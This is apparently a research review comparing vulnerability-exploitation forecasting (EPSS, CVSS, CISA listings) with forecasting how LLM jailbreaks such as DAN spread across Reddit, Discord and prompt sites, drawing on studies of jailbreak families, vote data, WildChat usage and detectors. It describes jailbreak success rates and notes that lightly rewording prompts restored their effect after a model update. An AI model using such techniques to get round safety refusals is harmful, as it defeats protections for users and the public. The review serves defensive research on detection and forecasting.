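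An organisation that sets a fixed cut-off also has to review it with each new version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a note on how effort relates to coverage, shows that the same cut-off flagged different numbers of flaws in versions 3 and 4, probably because version 4 was also trained on malware data. Choosing the flaws with the top 5% of scores, or whatever share the organisation has time for, avoids the problem.

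### New flaws are harder to forecast

Much of the success in the 30-day tests probably comes from flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Version 4's data showed attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws every month, while VulnCheck counted only 495 newly exploited flaws in half a year. The two counts use different evidence, but the gap is so wide that most of the 12,000 must already have been in use. Picking out the few recently published flaws that attackers will start to exploit is harder, and it is closer to the task a developer faces with a new jailbreak.

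Martinuz and Ceravolo tested this in November 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, removed the flaws that CISA had already listed as KEVs, and used each system to select 5% of the rest. They counted how many of the selected flaws CISA listed over the following 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

Among 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, CISA later listed 40. Selecting 1,919 flaws by EPSS score would have included 16 of those 40, compared with five by CVSS score and an average of two at random. EPSS lost this advantage for the first quarter of 2026, when it identified three of the 11 flaws that CISA later listed and CVSS identified four.

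Most of the CVSS selections depended on how ties were broken. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers selected in order of publication. Even the best possible selection from the tied flaws would have brought the CVSS total to only nine exploited flaws, well short of EPSS. In the 2026 group, the CVSS total could have been anywhere from one to five, so its lead of one flaw is no evidence that CVSS was better.

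EPSS's efficiency on the 2025 group was 0.83%, compared with 78.5% for the best-balanced cut-off in the 2022 test. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests counted different events. The 2022 test counted any exploitation attempt on a flaw of any age, while the 2025 test counted only new entries on a short official list that leaves out much exploitation. Each figure is correct for its own event, so a forecaster who quotes either has to say which event was counted.

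Waiting 30 days for evidence also had a drawback, because by then CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group, more than twice as many as it listed over the next 180 days. It had listed 70 of the 92 within a week of their publication.

### Why scoring systems disagree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Two of the systems were EPSS and CVSS. The others were SSVC, a decision tree that ends in a recommended action, and the Exploitability Index, a research tool that relies on a flaw's description and the product's history of exploited flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

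Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. A flaw can be severe and still unlikely to attract attackers. The study's design probably added to the disagreement. Koscinski and colleagues took every EPSS score from 9 July 2024, the day Microsoft disclosed the last batch of flaws. As a result, 142 flaws had no score yet, while those from April had been public for three months.

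CISA had listed 13 of the 600 flaws as exploited. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of at least 7 out of 10, while EPSS gave nine a probability below 10% and had no score for three. The study counts this in favour of CVSS, but CVSS also put more than half of the 600 flaws in its top three score bands, and a rule that flags most flaws will catch most of the exploited ones.

Hellsten and colleagues compared EPSS, CVSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, where several of the researchers work. They tested the four methods on a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015, and found that the methods disagreed considerably. EPSS gave very low scores to flaws in substation equipment, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of making money from such attacks. A low score could mislead a grid operator worried about a hostile state, since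 EPSS learns mostly from what attackers do across the whole internet.

The researchers converted the small 30-day probabilities to one-year probabilities to make them easier to compare, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). A 30-day probability of 1% becomes about 11.5%. The formula assumes the score stays constant all year, which they acknowledge is naive.

Researchers also differ on what to do when the scores conflict. Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining them into one, while Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging may amplify the noise. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, apply the scores one after the other. Their rule first selects flaws that CISA has listed or that have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, and from those keeps the ones with a CVSS score of at least 7. On 28,377 flaws, it covered 85.6% of the exploited ones and cut the urgent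 workload by about 95% compared with CVSS alone. This order suits a defender who wants to know both whether an attack is likely and whether it would matter.

### Social media as an early sign

In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015) used Twitter posts to predict which flaws attackers would exploit. Shimizu and Hashimoto credit the study with showing that Twitter discussion can point to real attacks before the usual threat reports do. The study also identified two problems that later researchers took up. Companies that record attacks don't cover all software equally, so a flaw with no recorded attacks may still have been exploited. Attackers can also post on Twitter to mislead the model.

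Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, tried to predict whether anyone would develop a functional exploit, one that achieves the flaw's full effect, rather than whether attackers would use it. They combined 1.4 million Twitter posts with technical write-ups and the demonstration code that researchers publish to prove that a flaw exists.

The existence of demonstration code was a poor predictor, because such code often only crashes the program. The code's complexity was a better predictor. A complicated demonstration suggests that a full exploit will be complicated too, since every exploit has to trigger the flaw first.

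In tests on 103,137 flaws, 86% of those that the model flagged one month after disclosure had a functional exploit, compared with 49% for existing methods. The model nearly reached its best performance within 10 days of disclosure. It still performed well when the researchers hid the evidence for 20% of the exploits, which matters because many exploits stay secret or appear only after a study ends.

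These results don't show how much of the improvement came from social media, because the model used several kinds of evidence. In EPSS, exploit code had more influence than Twitter mentions, and the third version did not filter out automated posts. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could plant posts or code to shift the scores. They knew of no case of this happening, and they expect the variety of sources to limit the effect.

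### Leakage from later evidence

Social media posts are especially prone to leakage, in which a model under test receives information that nobody had at the time of the supposed forecast. Suppose attackers start using a flaw on 10 May and 500 people post about the attacks over the next ten days. If a researcher later gives a model all the posts from May and asks which flaws attackers exploited that month, the results will be impressive because the model has learned to recognise the reaction to an attack. On 9 May, those 500 posts would not have existed for the model to use.

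Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, tried to measure how much this matters. They gave each flaw a decision time, a fixed period after its publication. In the strict test, the model trained on flaws from earlier years, ranked flaws from later years and received only evidence dated before the decision time. The careless test mixed the years at random and allowed evidence from any date. Both tests measured the share of flaws exploited after the decision time that appeared in the model's top 50.

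The careless test gave 4.4% and the strict test gave 0.5%, which the study reports as an 8.5-fold inflation. The inflation was fivefold when the target was a high EPSS score instead of exploitation.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the factor of 8.5 is unreliable. The strict test set contained 457 exploited flaws, so 0.5% is at most two of them, and one more or fewer would change the ratio greatly. Elsewhere in the study, a model that also used only earlier evidence reached 2.6%, and the careless result is less than twice that. The comparison also changed both the split between years and the filter on evidence, so we can't tell which inflated the result more.

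Alpay and Alpay also added EPSS scores to their model's inputs, which raised its result from 2.6% to 6.8%. They conclude that EPSS behaves almost like the answer and leave it out by default. A score published after the attacks would leak the answer, but one published before the decision time is a legitimate forecast that any defender could have used.

Leakage could also affect Shimizu and Hashimoto's sequential rule. Martinuz and Ceravolo point out that the rule's test took CISA's list and the EPSS scores from a single date for all flaws, rather than from a fixed time after each flaw's publication. If attackers had exploited a flaw before that date, the rule may have benefited from news of the attack. The December 2022 EPSS test guarded against this by fixing all inputs on 1 December and counting only exploitation attempts from then on.

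### Whether scores rise only after attacks begin

Even if EPSS does well in a test without leakage, its scores may rise mainly after attacks begin, too late to serve as a forecast. Koscinski and colleagues examined the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list, up to when CISA added each one. Only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score before they were listed. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) cites two other analyses in which scores were often low or missing when flaws entered the list.

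FIRST replies that recent attacks don't feed into the daily score. The model uses attack records only in training, to learn what exploited flaws look like, and then scores each flaw without using information about whether attacks on it have begun. One reason is that daily scores that tracked recent attacks would reveal data that FIRST's partners sell. The other is that when the developers tried adding recent attacks as an input, the model relied on them so heavily that it gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including flaws that attackers were exploiting unobserved. FIRST therefore advises defenders to act on evidence of exploitation when they have it and otherwise to use EPSS.

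The reply answers only part of the objection. Attack records may not enter the daily score directly, but news of attacks can. The third version's inputs included a flaw's presence on CISA's list, its mentions on Twitter and the number of references in its CVE entry. An attack can lead to a listing, more mentions and more references.

The 19.9% figure, though, makes EPSS look worse than it is. A score of 0.5 is a very high threshold when only a few per cent of flaws draw an attempt in a month. A flaw scored at 10% is well above average and may deserve early repair, even though nine in ten such flaws will see no attempt that month if the probabilities are right. With the top 5% of scores as the cut-off, EPSS caught 40% of the later listings in the 2025 group. Many of the unscored flaws may also have been zero-days, which EPSS can't score until they have a CVE entry.

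One case from Martinuz and Ceravolo shows why it is hard to tell whether an EPSS score rose before attacks began. A flaw published on 19 December 2025 had a score of 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days, and CISA listed it on 11 March 2026. The score rose almost two months before the listing. But the listing date, often the only date available, doesn't show when the attacks began, so the score may have risen before or after that.

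## The spread of "Do Anything Now" prompts in 2023

Nobody publishes a record of jailbreak attacks like the attack data behind EPSS. The earliest substitute is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first study to measure how jailbreaks spread across several platforms. Its title is the full name of DAN, the best-known jailbreak of the time. The study covered ChatGPT's first year. It gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, grouped similar prompts, and recorded where and when each group appeared. Models and forums have changed a great deal since, so its figures are better evidence of how jailbreaks can spread than of how fast they spread today.

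Shen and colleagues released the first version of their study in August 2023, covering 666 jailbreak prompts posted up to early May. The revised version, released in May 2024, covers all of 2023, and some of the early findings did not hold over the longer period.

### Collecting the prompts

The 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites for sharing prompts and two existing datasets. One of the websites was JailbreakChat, where users also voted on whether each jailbreak worked. Together the sources held 15,140 prompts, most of which contained no jailbreak.

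The researchers found jailbreaks mainly through labels that users had added themselves. For example, they took 176 prompts from the forum r/ChatGPT, which had 163,549 posts, using only posts with tags such as "Jailbreak". As a check, three people independently classified 400 prompts from the early collection and agreed almost every time. The collection therefore probably contains few mislabelled prompts, but it leaves out jailbreaks that people posted on r/ChatGPT without a tag.

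The data from Shen and colleagues also leaves out most private sharing. They describe Discord as a private platform, but they found their six servers through a public directory, among the 20 largest matching the word "ChatGPT". They could not see closed groups, or jailbreaks that someone kept secret to sell to criminals.

### Grouping the prompts into families

People often change a jailbreak before they repost it, so Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similarity, in three steps. Matching only identical texts would have counted every variant as a new jailbreak.

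The researchers first compared every pair of prompts using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. For example, turning "cat" into "carts" takes two insertions. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. The 1,405 prompts form 986,310 possible pairs, of which only 0.457%, or about 4,500, scored above 0.5.

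Finally, the Louvain algorithm divided this network into 131 groups, with many links inside each group and few between groups. Three other algorithms found 127, 130 and 140, so the total depends little on the choice of algorithm. The threshold probably matters more, and the researchers chose it by looking at how the similarity scores were distributed.

Shen and colleagues call the groups "communities", but "families" is a clearer name because the groups consist of texts rather than people. One jailbreak can span several families. "DAN" is among the main keywords of three of the eight largest families in the first version, so the method split what many users would have called one jailbreak. A translation or a thorough rewrite would also start a new family. There were therefore probably fewer separate ideas in circulation than families, and each idea spread further than the size of its family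 suggests.

### Many small families and a few large ones

About 91% of the families stayed small. On average, a small family appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from its first sighting to its last. The large families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

These counts cover only people who posted a jailbreak, and most users of a jailbreak never post it, so 9% can't be taken as the base rate for jailbreaks that spread widely. In spring 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but by November only 183 accounts had posted the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected there. A family with two posters may have had thousands of users or almost none.

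The contrast between 42 and 208 days is also less informative than it looks, because a family's duration depends partly on its number of posts. Duration is the time between a family's first and last posts, so a family with one post has a duration of zero, and each further post can extend it. If *n* posts fell at random within a fixed period, the average gap between the first and last would be (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of that period. Over a year, that is about 122 days for two posts and 330 days for 20, even if people's interest in the second family lasted no longer than their interest in the first. The number of posts also limits the number of sources, since a family with two posts can't come from seven sources.

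In the first version, four of the eight largest families were last seen on 7 May 2023, the final day of data collection, so their recorded durations are also minimums.

A forecaster could avoid much of this overlap by fixing the periods in advance. For each family, they could count the sources it reached in its first 30 days, then count the new posts in the next 90 days. That would test whether early spread predicts later spread, which the averages for small and large families can't do.

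### From Reddit and Discord to the prompt websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and on the prompt websites later. The family Shen and colleagues call Basic, which contains the original DAN prompt, first appeared on the forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other Reddit forums or Discord servers on 9 February. On average, the websites were 23 days behind the first sighting on Reddit or Discord.

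The move of jailbreaks from forums to prompt-sharing websites could greatly increase their use, because some of these sites made them easier to run. For example, the browser extension AIPRM let its users, who numbered about a million, apply prompts without copying them from a forum.

The 23 days are only a rough estimate of how much warning a developer would get, because they cover only families that reached a website, just as time-to-exploit covers only exploited flaws. The figure also rests on few cases. The first version's average of 19.6 days could have covered at most seven of the eight largest families, because the eighth had not left Discord. A prompt could also have circulated outside the 14 sources before anyone posted it on Reddit, so the first sighting may not be its origin.

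Anarchy was the family that stayed on Discord. Its users explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. In the first version's data, it appeared only on Discord, between 3 and 27 April 2023, so a forecaster watching only Reddit and the websites would have missed it. But secrecy also limits how many people can use a jailbreak, so Anarchy is a better example of slow detection than of hidden mass use.

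Shen and colleagues concluded in 2023, from this family and two others that circulated mainly on Discord, that jailbreak sharing was moving from public platforms to private ones. With the full-year data, they concluded instead that it was moving to the prompt websites. The table combines the first version's counts with those on the project's data page, *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs*.

| Where people posted the jailbreaks | Up to early May 2023 | Up to December 2023 |
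|---|---|---|
| Reddit (3 forums) | 205 (31%) | 425 (30%) |
| Discord (6 servers) | 295 (44%) | 469 (33%) |
| Prompt websites (3) | 164 (25%) | 509 (36%) |
| Existing datasets (2) | 2 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Total | 666 | 1,405 |

The move to websites was mostly a move to FlowGPT, which went from 66 jailbreaks to 405 and accounted for almost all of the websites' growth. The other two sites added six between them, and the collection has no prompts from either after June. The early move to Discord did not last, which is a reason to be careful with any trend based on a few months of posts.

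### Who posted the jailbreaks

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 79% shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept posting and improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

Accounts that posted repeatedly still supplied a large part of the collection. About 1,320 of the jailbreaks came from sources that record accounts. If one-time posters supplied about 630 of these, the remaining fifth of accounts supplied roughly 690, or about four each. Somebody who posted on both Reddit and Discord would normally count as two accounts.

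A developer could learn something by following the 28 most persistent accounts, but could identify them only in hindsight. In January 2023, a forecaster couldn't have distinguished accounts that would post for the rest of the year from those that would never post again. Most newly posted jailbreaks came from accounts with no earlier record for a forecaster to use.

### Whether effective jailbreaks spread further

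Shen and colleagues suggested that the larger families were probably more effective. This is plausible, because people have little reason to repost a prompt that fails. If it were true, a developer could test a new jailbreak on the day it appeared and use the success rate to forecast its spread.

The first version contains the numbers for a rough check. The researchers took three prompts from each of the eight largest families: the earliest, the latest and the one most similar to the others. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 forbidden subjects, asked every question five times and counted how often the model gave a real answer. The table shows the results for a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

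| Family | Prompts | Days from first to last sighting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43 | 119 | 50.8% |
| Advanced | 35 | 88 | 87.6% |
| Start Prompt | 32 | 86 | 76.6% |
| Toxic | 23 | 42 | 80.9% |
| Opposite | 19 | 95 | 68.6% |
| Anarchy | 18 | 24 | 51.5% |
| Guidelines | 17 | 56 | 66.2% |
| Virtualization | 9 | 68 | 84.6% |

The day counts for Anarchy and Guidelines come from the dates each was first and last seen. The study swaps the two durations, apparently by mistake.

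In these figures, a family's success rate did not predict its spread. The largest family had the lowest success rate, and the smallest had the second highest. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the families in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the whole table, it is −0.07 between success rate and number of prompts, and −0.05 between success rate and duration.

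Eight cases are too few to rule out a relationship, however. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so even a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed. The result also depends heavily on the Basic family, without which the correlations rise to 0.39 for the number of prompts and 0.43 for duration.

Basic's success rate may well be misleading. It was the oldest and best-known family, with almost two months of public posts before the date of the tested model, so OpenAI had time to train the model against it. If it did, Basic may have worked well while it was spreading and scored badly later because it had become widely known. A fair test would measure each jailbreak's success when it first appeared, on the model people were using that day.

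All eight families had already spread more than most others, which further weakens the comparison. Perhaps a jailbreak has to work reasonably well to spread at all, and above that level other factors determine how far it spreads. Checking this would require success rates for the small families too.

The success rates also include questions that needed no jailbreak. When the researchers asked the questions directly, GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of them, including 96.7% of those on political lobbying and 78.0% of those asking for legal advice. Basic's 50.8% is only about ten points higher, and its successes were mainly on subjects like these. For illegal activity, by contrast, the eight families together raised the rate from 5.3% to 52.8%. Developers can measure how much a jailbreak adds by subtracting the rate for direct questions and looking at the dangerous subjects separately.

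The most effective prompts in Advanced and Toxic, the second and fourth largest families, worked across all 13 subjects. This fits the argument by Piet and colleagues that universal jailbreaks attract more users, although two families are too few to establish it. Length doesn't seem to have put people off, perhaps because a long prompt is as easy to copy and paste as a short one. The prompts in Advanced and Start Prompt averaged more than 900 tokens (words or pieces of words), about twice as many as those in Basic, yet both families were among the three largest.

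### The November 2023 update

For most of 2023, the available defences did little against these jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tested filters from OpenAI, Nvidia and the OpenChatKit project on GPT-3.5. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 70.8% without a filter, and none of the three lowered it by more than six percentage points. In the full-year data, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked for all of that time, because an old post stays on a forum after the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

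OpenAI's November 2023 model update had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of most tested prompts to below 10%. It came ten months after the first Basic prompt in the collection, while jailbreaks typically took about three weeks to spread from Reddit or Discord to the websites. OpenAI had probably made smaller fixes in between, given Basic's low score. Even so, a forecast in early 2023 of which families would spread would have been useful, because there were months to act on it.

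The researchers then made small changes to the wording of the most effective prompts, which restored much of their success. The update had evidently taught the model to refuse familiar wording more reliably than the requests behind it. A developer who tested only the original prompts would have concluded that the fix had worked, even though users could still get answers by editing a few words.

A forecast should therefore cover a whole family of prompts rather than one text. A lightly edited prompt would normally still meet the 0.5 similarity threshold for its family, so a developer counting by family would notice if it came back into use. The classifier tested by Peng and colleagues addresses the same weakness by learning from many machine-written imitations of each jailbreak. But the rewording result is based on the most effective prompts, and less effective ones might not recover so easily.

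### What became of the forums

JailbreakChat, one of the three websites in the study, was maintained only from early 2023 to 2024, according to Piet and colleagues. On Reddit, r/ChatGPTJailbreak kept growing, from about 13,500 members in spring 2023 to more than 229,000 by the end of 2025.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, partial view of where people shared jailbreaks. It collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025, with 43% found on Discord, 31% on Reddit, 18% on the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% on security forums. The study also monitored X but attributes none of the prompts to it.

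These shares don't continue the 2023 series, because the survey covered different places. It left out prompt websites such as FlowGPT, and the three Reddit forums it monitored did not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It also captured only one point in time. The software could in principle follow a prompt from one platform to another, but the study's example of this is hypothetical, so it provides no new figures for the lags.

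Gasmi and colleagues tested the prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The overall success rate was only 2.0%, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models probably resist forum jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5 did, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The 2025 test ran each prompt in 71 altered forms, and some of these changes may have spoiled prompts that worked as written. In another 44.9% of attempts, the model neither clearly refused nor fully complied. The average also hides the few prompts that work well, which are the ones people would copy.

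In mid-December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The notice on the forum's page cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, and members said they had received no warning. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion post, complains that Reddit gave no detailed reason. Some users guessed that Reddit wanted to protect its data-sharing deals with AI companies, but neither source gives evidence for this.

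Other platforms were tightening their rules at the same time. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub was removing repositories and that X changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking and other attempts to override safety controls from 15 January 2026. Many of the users displaced from Reddit moved to Discord, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms.

The ban makes the method of the 2023 study harder to repeat. r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225 of the 425 jailbreaks that the study collected from three Reddit forums. Anyone counting public posts would see a sharp drop on Reddit at the end of 2025, even if people kept sharing as many jailbreaks as before in places that researchers can't easily search.

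## Votes on JailbreakChat as a signal of use

Counts of public posts measure sharing, but most people who use a jailbreak never post it. Votes come a little closer to measuring use, because someone who votes on a jailbreak has probably tried it. JailbreakChat, one of the prompt websites that Shen and colleagues covered, let logged-in users upvote prompts that worked and downvote those that failed. Alex Albert, then a computer science student at the University of Washington, created the site in early 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Piet and colleagues used its votes to reconstruct how 76 jailbreaks rose and fell over that year.

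### From archived pages to simulated use

The Internet Archive had saved copies of the site, including its vote counts, at irregular intervals. Piet and colleagues collected 188 of these snapshots, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023. They kept the 76 jailbreaks that fit in a single message and had a marked slot for the user's own request.

Some days had several snapshots and others had none, so the researchers assumed that votes changed at a steady pace between snapshots. If a jailbreak had 100 net votes (votes for minus votes against) on Monday and 140 on Friday, they would estimate 120 for Wednesday.

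They then simulated which jailbreaks people would have used, drawing ten a day and 3,000 in all. Each draw had an equal chance of representing a novice or an experienced user. Novices want any jailbreak that works and are most likely to come across a well-known one, so the model has them choose in proportion to net votes. Experienced users follow the latest discoveries, so they choose in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. Each jailbreak *i* gets a weight *w*:

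Novice: wᵢ = vᵢ if vᵢ is positive, otherwise 0

Experienced: wᵢ = dvᵢ/dt if dvᵢ/dt is positive, otherwise 0

Here v is the number of net votes and dv/dt is its rate of change, for example in votes per day. With *m* jailbreaks on the site, the probability that a user picks jailbreak *i* is its share of the total weight:

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

The table applies the two formulas to three invented jailbreaks.

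| Jailbreak | Net votes | Change per day | Picked by a novice | Picked by an experienced user | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | +5 | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| B | 300 | −2 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| C | 100 | +15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Novices favour A and experienced users favour C. Overall, C is as popular as A despite having only a sixth of the votes. B gets nothing from experienced users because it is losing votes. If both trends continued, C would overtake A in total votes after 50 days. A forecaster who watched the rate of change would therefore notice C about seven weeks before one who watched the totals.

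The overall column depends on an assumed even split between the two kinds of user. If nine in ten users were novices, A's share would be 56.5% and C's 16.5%.

### What the votes leave out

The simulation shows what use would have looked like if people chose jailbreaks the way the model assumes. Piet and colleagues did not observe anyone using these jailbreaks, so their data can't show whether votes predict use.

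Net votes measure approval more than use. A jailbreak with 500 votes for and 450 against has the same score as one with 50 for and none against, though 950 people voted on the first. Total votes might therefore be a better guide to use. The site also listed prompts by net votes, so those at the top were easier to find and probably gained more votes as a result. Votes also don't count repeated use, since a person can vote for a jailbreak once but use it hundreds of times.

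For a forecaster, the most serious problem is how the study dates each jailbreak. Piet and colleagues found the day on which a jailbreak received the most net votes, treated that day as its first appearance, and dropped all earlier votes. Suppose someone uploaded a jailbreak on 1 March and it received its most net votes on 22 March. The dataset would omit the three weeks before the peak, when a warning would have helped. This dating makes sense for testing detectors, which was the study's purpose, but a forecasting test built on it would suffer from leakage because nobody can identify a peak day until it has passed. Filling gaps between snapshots causes a smaller leak, because an estimate for a Wednesday, for example, uses Friday's count.

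The original snapshots still contain the early votes, so a researcher could compare each jailbreak's votes in its first week with the number it gained in the following month. This would test whether early votes predict later votes, but not whether either predicts use.

### Seven jailbreaks with recorded use

*WildChat* (2024) provides a small record of actual use. Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The table shows the seven most prominent, counting each address as one user and a use as successful if an automated filter flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic.

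| Jailbreak | Users | Uses | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 531 | 2,337 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 294 | 1,684 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
| Narotica | 211 | 3,903 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| EroticaChan | 88 | 883 | 10.0 | 65.9% |
| Alphabreak | 72 | 356 | 4.9 | 38.4% |
| 4chan user | 56 | 408 | 7.3 | 60.8% |
| JailMommy | 45 | 274 | 6.1 | 71.2% |

The jailbreak with the most users had the lowest success rate, and the one with the fewest users had the highest. The rank correlation between users and success is −0.36, and about zero if Do Anything Now is excluded. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but among the 2023 prompt families, the best-known one also scored worst.

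However, the success rates aren't fully comparable. Some of these prompts exist to produce erotic text, which the filters flag readily. Do Anything Now's low rate may partly reflect what people used it to ask for, which might include things that no toxicity filter would notice.

The ranking also depends on whether a developer counts users or uses. Narotica had fewer than half as many users as Do Anything Now but far more uses. Mass use depends on the number of users, so ranking jailbreaks by flagged messages could put the wrong one first.

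Only 0.26% of the addresses used the most popular jailbreak. If no address used more than one of the seven jailbreaks, 1,297 addresses, or about 0.6%, used one.

WildChat and the JailbreakChat snapshots overlap from April to December 2023. Because people often pasted prompts unchanged, a researcher could search WildChat's conversations for the 76 jailbreaks and check whether the votes on a given day predicted how much each jailbreak was used over the following weeks. Piet and colleagues used WildChat mainly as a source of harmless prompts and don't report such a comparison.

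### A detector that went out of date

Piet and colleagues built the simulation to find out how quickly a safeguard classifier becomes outdated. They added 19,650 harmless prompts to the 3,000 simulated uses, along with about 900 universal jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data.

Selecting those 900 also produced evidence against their belief that most jailbreaks in real use are universal. Of 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks, they confirmed only 938 as universal. They excluded another 1,036, all from FlowGPT, because most were single-purpose role-play prompts for producing explicit content. FlowGPT accounted for almost all the growth of the prompt websites in 2023, so prompts that couldn't be reused for other requests may have made up much of that growth.

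A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The miss rates given earlier, 4% without retraining and 0.3% with weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels, are averages over the whole period. Retraining weekly on human labels instead did no better.

Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If a new variant shares most of its wording with jailbreaks in the training data, the classifier flags it as a jailbreak. Retraining on that variant teaches the classifier the unfamiliar part of its wording. The classifier can then flag the next variant, even if that part is all the two variants share.

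The same process makes detection worse for jailbreaks that look nothing like the earlier ones, because the classifier labels them harmless and is then retrained on those labels.

The process also worked less well when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month. With at most 1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, the classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks when it retrained weekly on its own labels and 96.3% when it did so every two months. With human labels each week, it caught 99.8%. Without any retraining it caught 98.0%, so learning from its own labels may have done slight harm. These figures come from single runs, though, so differences of a point or so could be chance.

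They also tested the classifier on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, it caught only 14% of one kind and 10% of the other. A second method, called active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It takes prompts that have drawn a harmful reply, separates the reusable exploit from the request, and tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, it reports a jailbreak. In effect, this measures how universal a jailbreak is, which a developer could do on the day of discovery, before anyone has voted on or reposted it.

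Repetition probably also helped keep the miss rate at 0.3%. The simulation drew 3,000 uses from 74 jailbreaks (two of the 76 never came up), or about 40 uses each, with a different harmful request every time. Once the classifier had learned one copy of a jailbreak, it could easily detect the others. Novices kept choosing prompts with many accumulated votes, so old jailbreaks stayed in the data and the mixture changed slowly. Real users also copy popular prompts, so the repetition is partly realistic, but the study assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

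*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect unfamiliar techniques. The method compares a stream of attacks with each known type and raises an alarm only when none of them fits. It detected 45.8% of unseen types when it considered only recent prompts and 64.8% when it used the whole history. A developer could use such an alarm to decide when to stop trusting the classifier's labels, but it would still miss many new techniques.

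*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor in which people make that judgement. Analysts confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, then software writes training data and updates the classifier. The confirmation step makes it harder for an attacker to feed the system false examples. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the old manual process. These times exclude the period before anyone notices the threat, which a good forecast or alarm could shorten. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of which were new harmful subjects rather than jailbreaks. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product.

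### 2.2 million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for jailbreaks in a much larger set of real conversations. It combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations and counted 36,288 successful and 73,941 failed jailbreak attempts, together about 5% of the total.

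Those counts depend on an unusually broad definition. An automated filter gave each message a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. The user's intention didn't matter, so if someone insulted a chatbot and got a polite answer, that counted as a failed jailbreak. A calmly worded request for help with a weapon could count as normal conversation.

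The researchers then asked whether jailbreak attempts were more complex than ordinary conversation. In a sample of 103,981 conversations, they compared users' messages on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how well a language model could predict the text. For each measure they calculated Cliff's delta, the probability that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and they treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

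Only three of 36 comparisons fell outside that range, all of them between successful attempts and normal conversations. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20. Ignoring ties, a message from a successful attempt was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to the complexity of human-written jailbreaks, and they dispute the idea of an endless arms race between attackers and developers.

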